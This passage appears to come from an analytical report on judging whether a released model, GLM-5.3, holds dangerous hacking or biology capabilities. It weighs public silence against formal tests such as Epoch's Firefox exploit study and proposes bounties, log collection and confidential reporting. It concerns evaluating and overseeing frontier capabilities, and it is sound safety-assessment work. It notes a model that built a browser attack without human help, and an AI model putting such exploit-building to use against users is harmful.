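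We start with a 50% probability that GLM-5.3 can do to Chrome what it did to Firefox. For illustration, we assume that if it can, there is a 40% chance that nobody would report it publicly and a 30% chance that a serious test like Epoch's would find nothing.

| Relation between the two legs | Chance that both miss | Probability of the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Public silence alone | 40% | 28.6% |
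| Both legs, independent | 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% | 10.7% |
| Both legs, with a 20% chance of one shared obstacle | 22.5% | 18.4% |
| Both legs, with the test missing only what the public also missed | 30% | 23.1% |

In the third row, there is a 20% chance that the task needs a kind of harness nobody has built yet, in which case both legs fail. Otherwise, the public misses the capability 25% of the time and the test misses it 12.5% of the time, independently. These figures reproduce the separate miss rates of 40% and 30%, and give a 22.5% chance that both miss (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.125). Treating the two legs as independent overall would have put the remaining probability at a little over half its actual value. The second leg still lowered that probability by ten percentage points.

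The first Japanese result could easily have misled an assessor. If the institute had published the score of 0.61, it would have seemed to confirm the institute's early October report and Lambert's impression that little had changed. An assessor might have counted these as three pieces of reassuring evidence. But anyone whose harness mishandled the model's reasoning in the same way would also have seen the model fail, so the public failures and the official score could have had the same cause.

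Positive results need less care of this kind, but they can also share assumptions. Zhipu, CAISI and the Japanese institute all used ExploitBench, so all three scores would be too high if GLM-5.3 had memorised published exploits for V8. Epoch's attack used newer repairs in a different browser and Irregular's used whole networks, so both are more valuable than a fourth run of ExploitBench would have been.

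The best second test is therefore the one that removes the most likely obstacle to a public demonstration, even if another test is more precise.

### Making public probing more informative

For hacking, an obvious step is a bounty programme like those for software flaws. It could pay for a verified exploit that the entrant's copy of the model built without human help, provided the entrant first reported the flaw to the software's owner. In the middle case above, where a month of silence lowers the probability from 50% to 28%, a bounty that tripled the chance of publication would raise λ from 2 to 6, but the probability would still be 23% after that month.

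Rewarding unusual methods would be a better use of the organisers' money. If prizes for new harnesses and fine-tunes cut u from 0.3 to 0.1 and λ stayed at 2, the probability would fall to 18%. With both changes, it would fall to 9%. Bounty hunters move on to newer targets, so the programme would also need to publish how many people were still trying, or an abandoned model would appear safer every month.

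A bounty for successes still leaves failures unrecorded. Collecting logs would cost less than a bounty, since most harnesses already produce them. In the Japanese test, the institute learned from its logs that GLM-5.3 had left most of its work ungraded. Without them, it would have known only that the model scored poorly. Volunteers could submit their logs with any exploit removed, and an organiser could pay a small amount for each competent failure after checking the log for signs that the harness had broken.

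Confidential reporting would help with discoveries that nobody should publish. A researcher who finds that a model gives accurate help with a pathogen could tell a body such as CAISI, which could then announce how many credible reports it had received without describing them.

On its own, however, such a channel would barely change the assessment of GLM-5.3. Suppose it raised the chance that the assessor learns of a recognised success from 10% to 100%, and cut u from 0.7 to 0.5. λ would rise from 0.001 to 0.01, and the 20% prior would fall only to 19.9%. Secrecy is an obstacle in biology, but the larger one is that almost no qualified people are trying.

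Hiring qualified people would change that. If the model had the capability, and ten competent teams each had a 50% chance of demonstrating it in a supervised study with harmless materials, the chance that all ten would fail through bad luck would be about 0.1%. Allowing a 20% chance of some obstacle common to all ten, their failure would lower the 20% prior to 4.8%. This would be a directed test rather than public use, and it would cost far more than a web form, but it is the only one of these measures from which we would learn much about biology.

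Planted abilities would also help, but a developer has to plant them before release. For a model that is already public, testers could instead use harmless abilities they have found privately. They would write down 20 of them, keep the list sealed for six months and count how many the public finds in that time.

Epoch's experiment comes close to supplying one such item for GLM-5.3. The model could already attack Firefox on 17 September, when the first of the six releases became current. The first public demonstration was Epoch's, about six weeks later. One case can't establish a rate, and a criminal may have found the attack earlier and said nothing. But it is a direct observation of the public missing a dangerous ability that about $1,000 of computing could reveal. Mozilla's 200 million users escaped harm only because the people who found the attack told Mozilla first.
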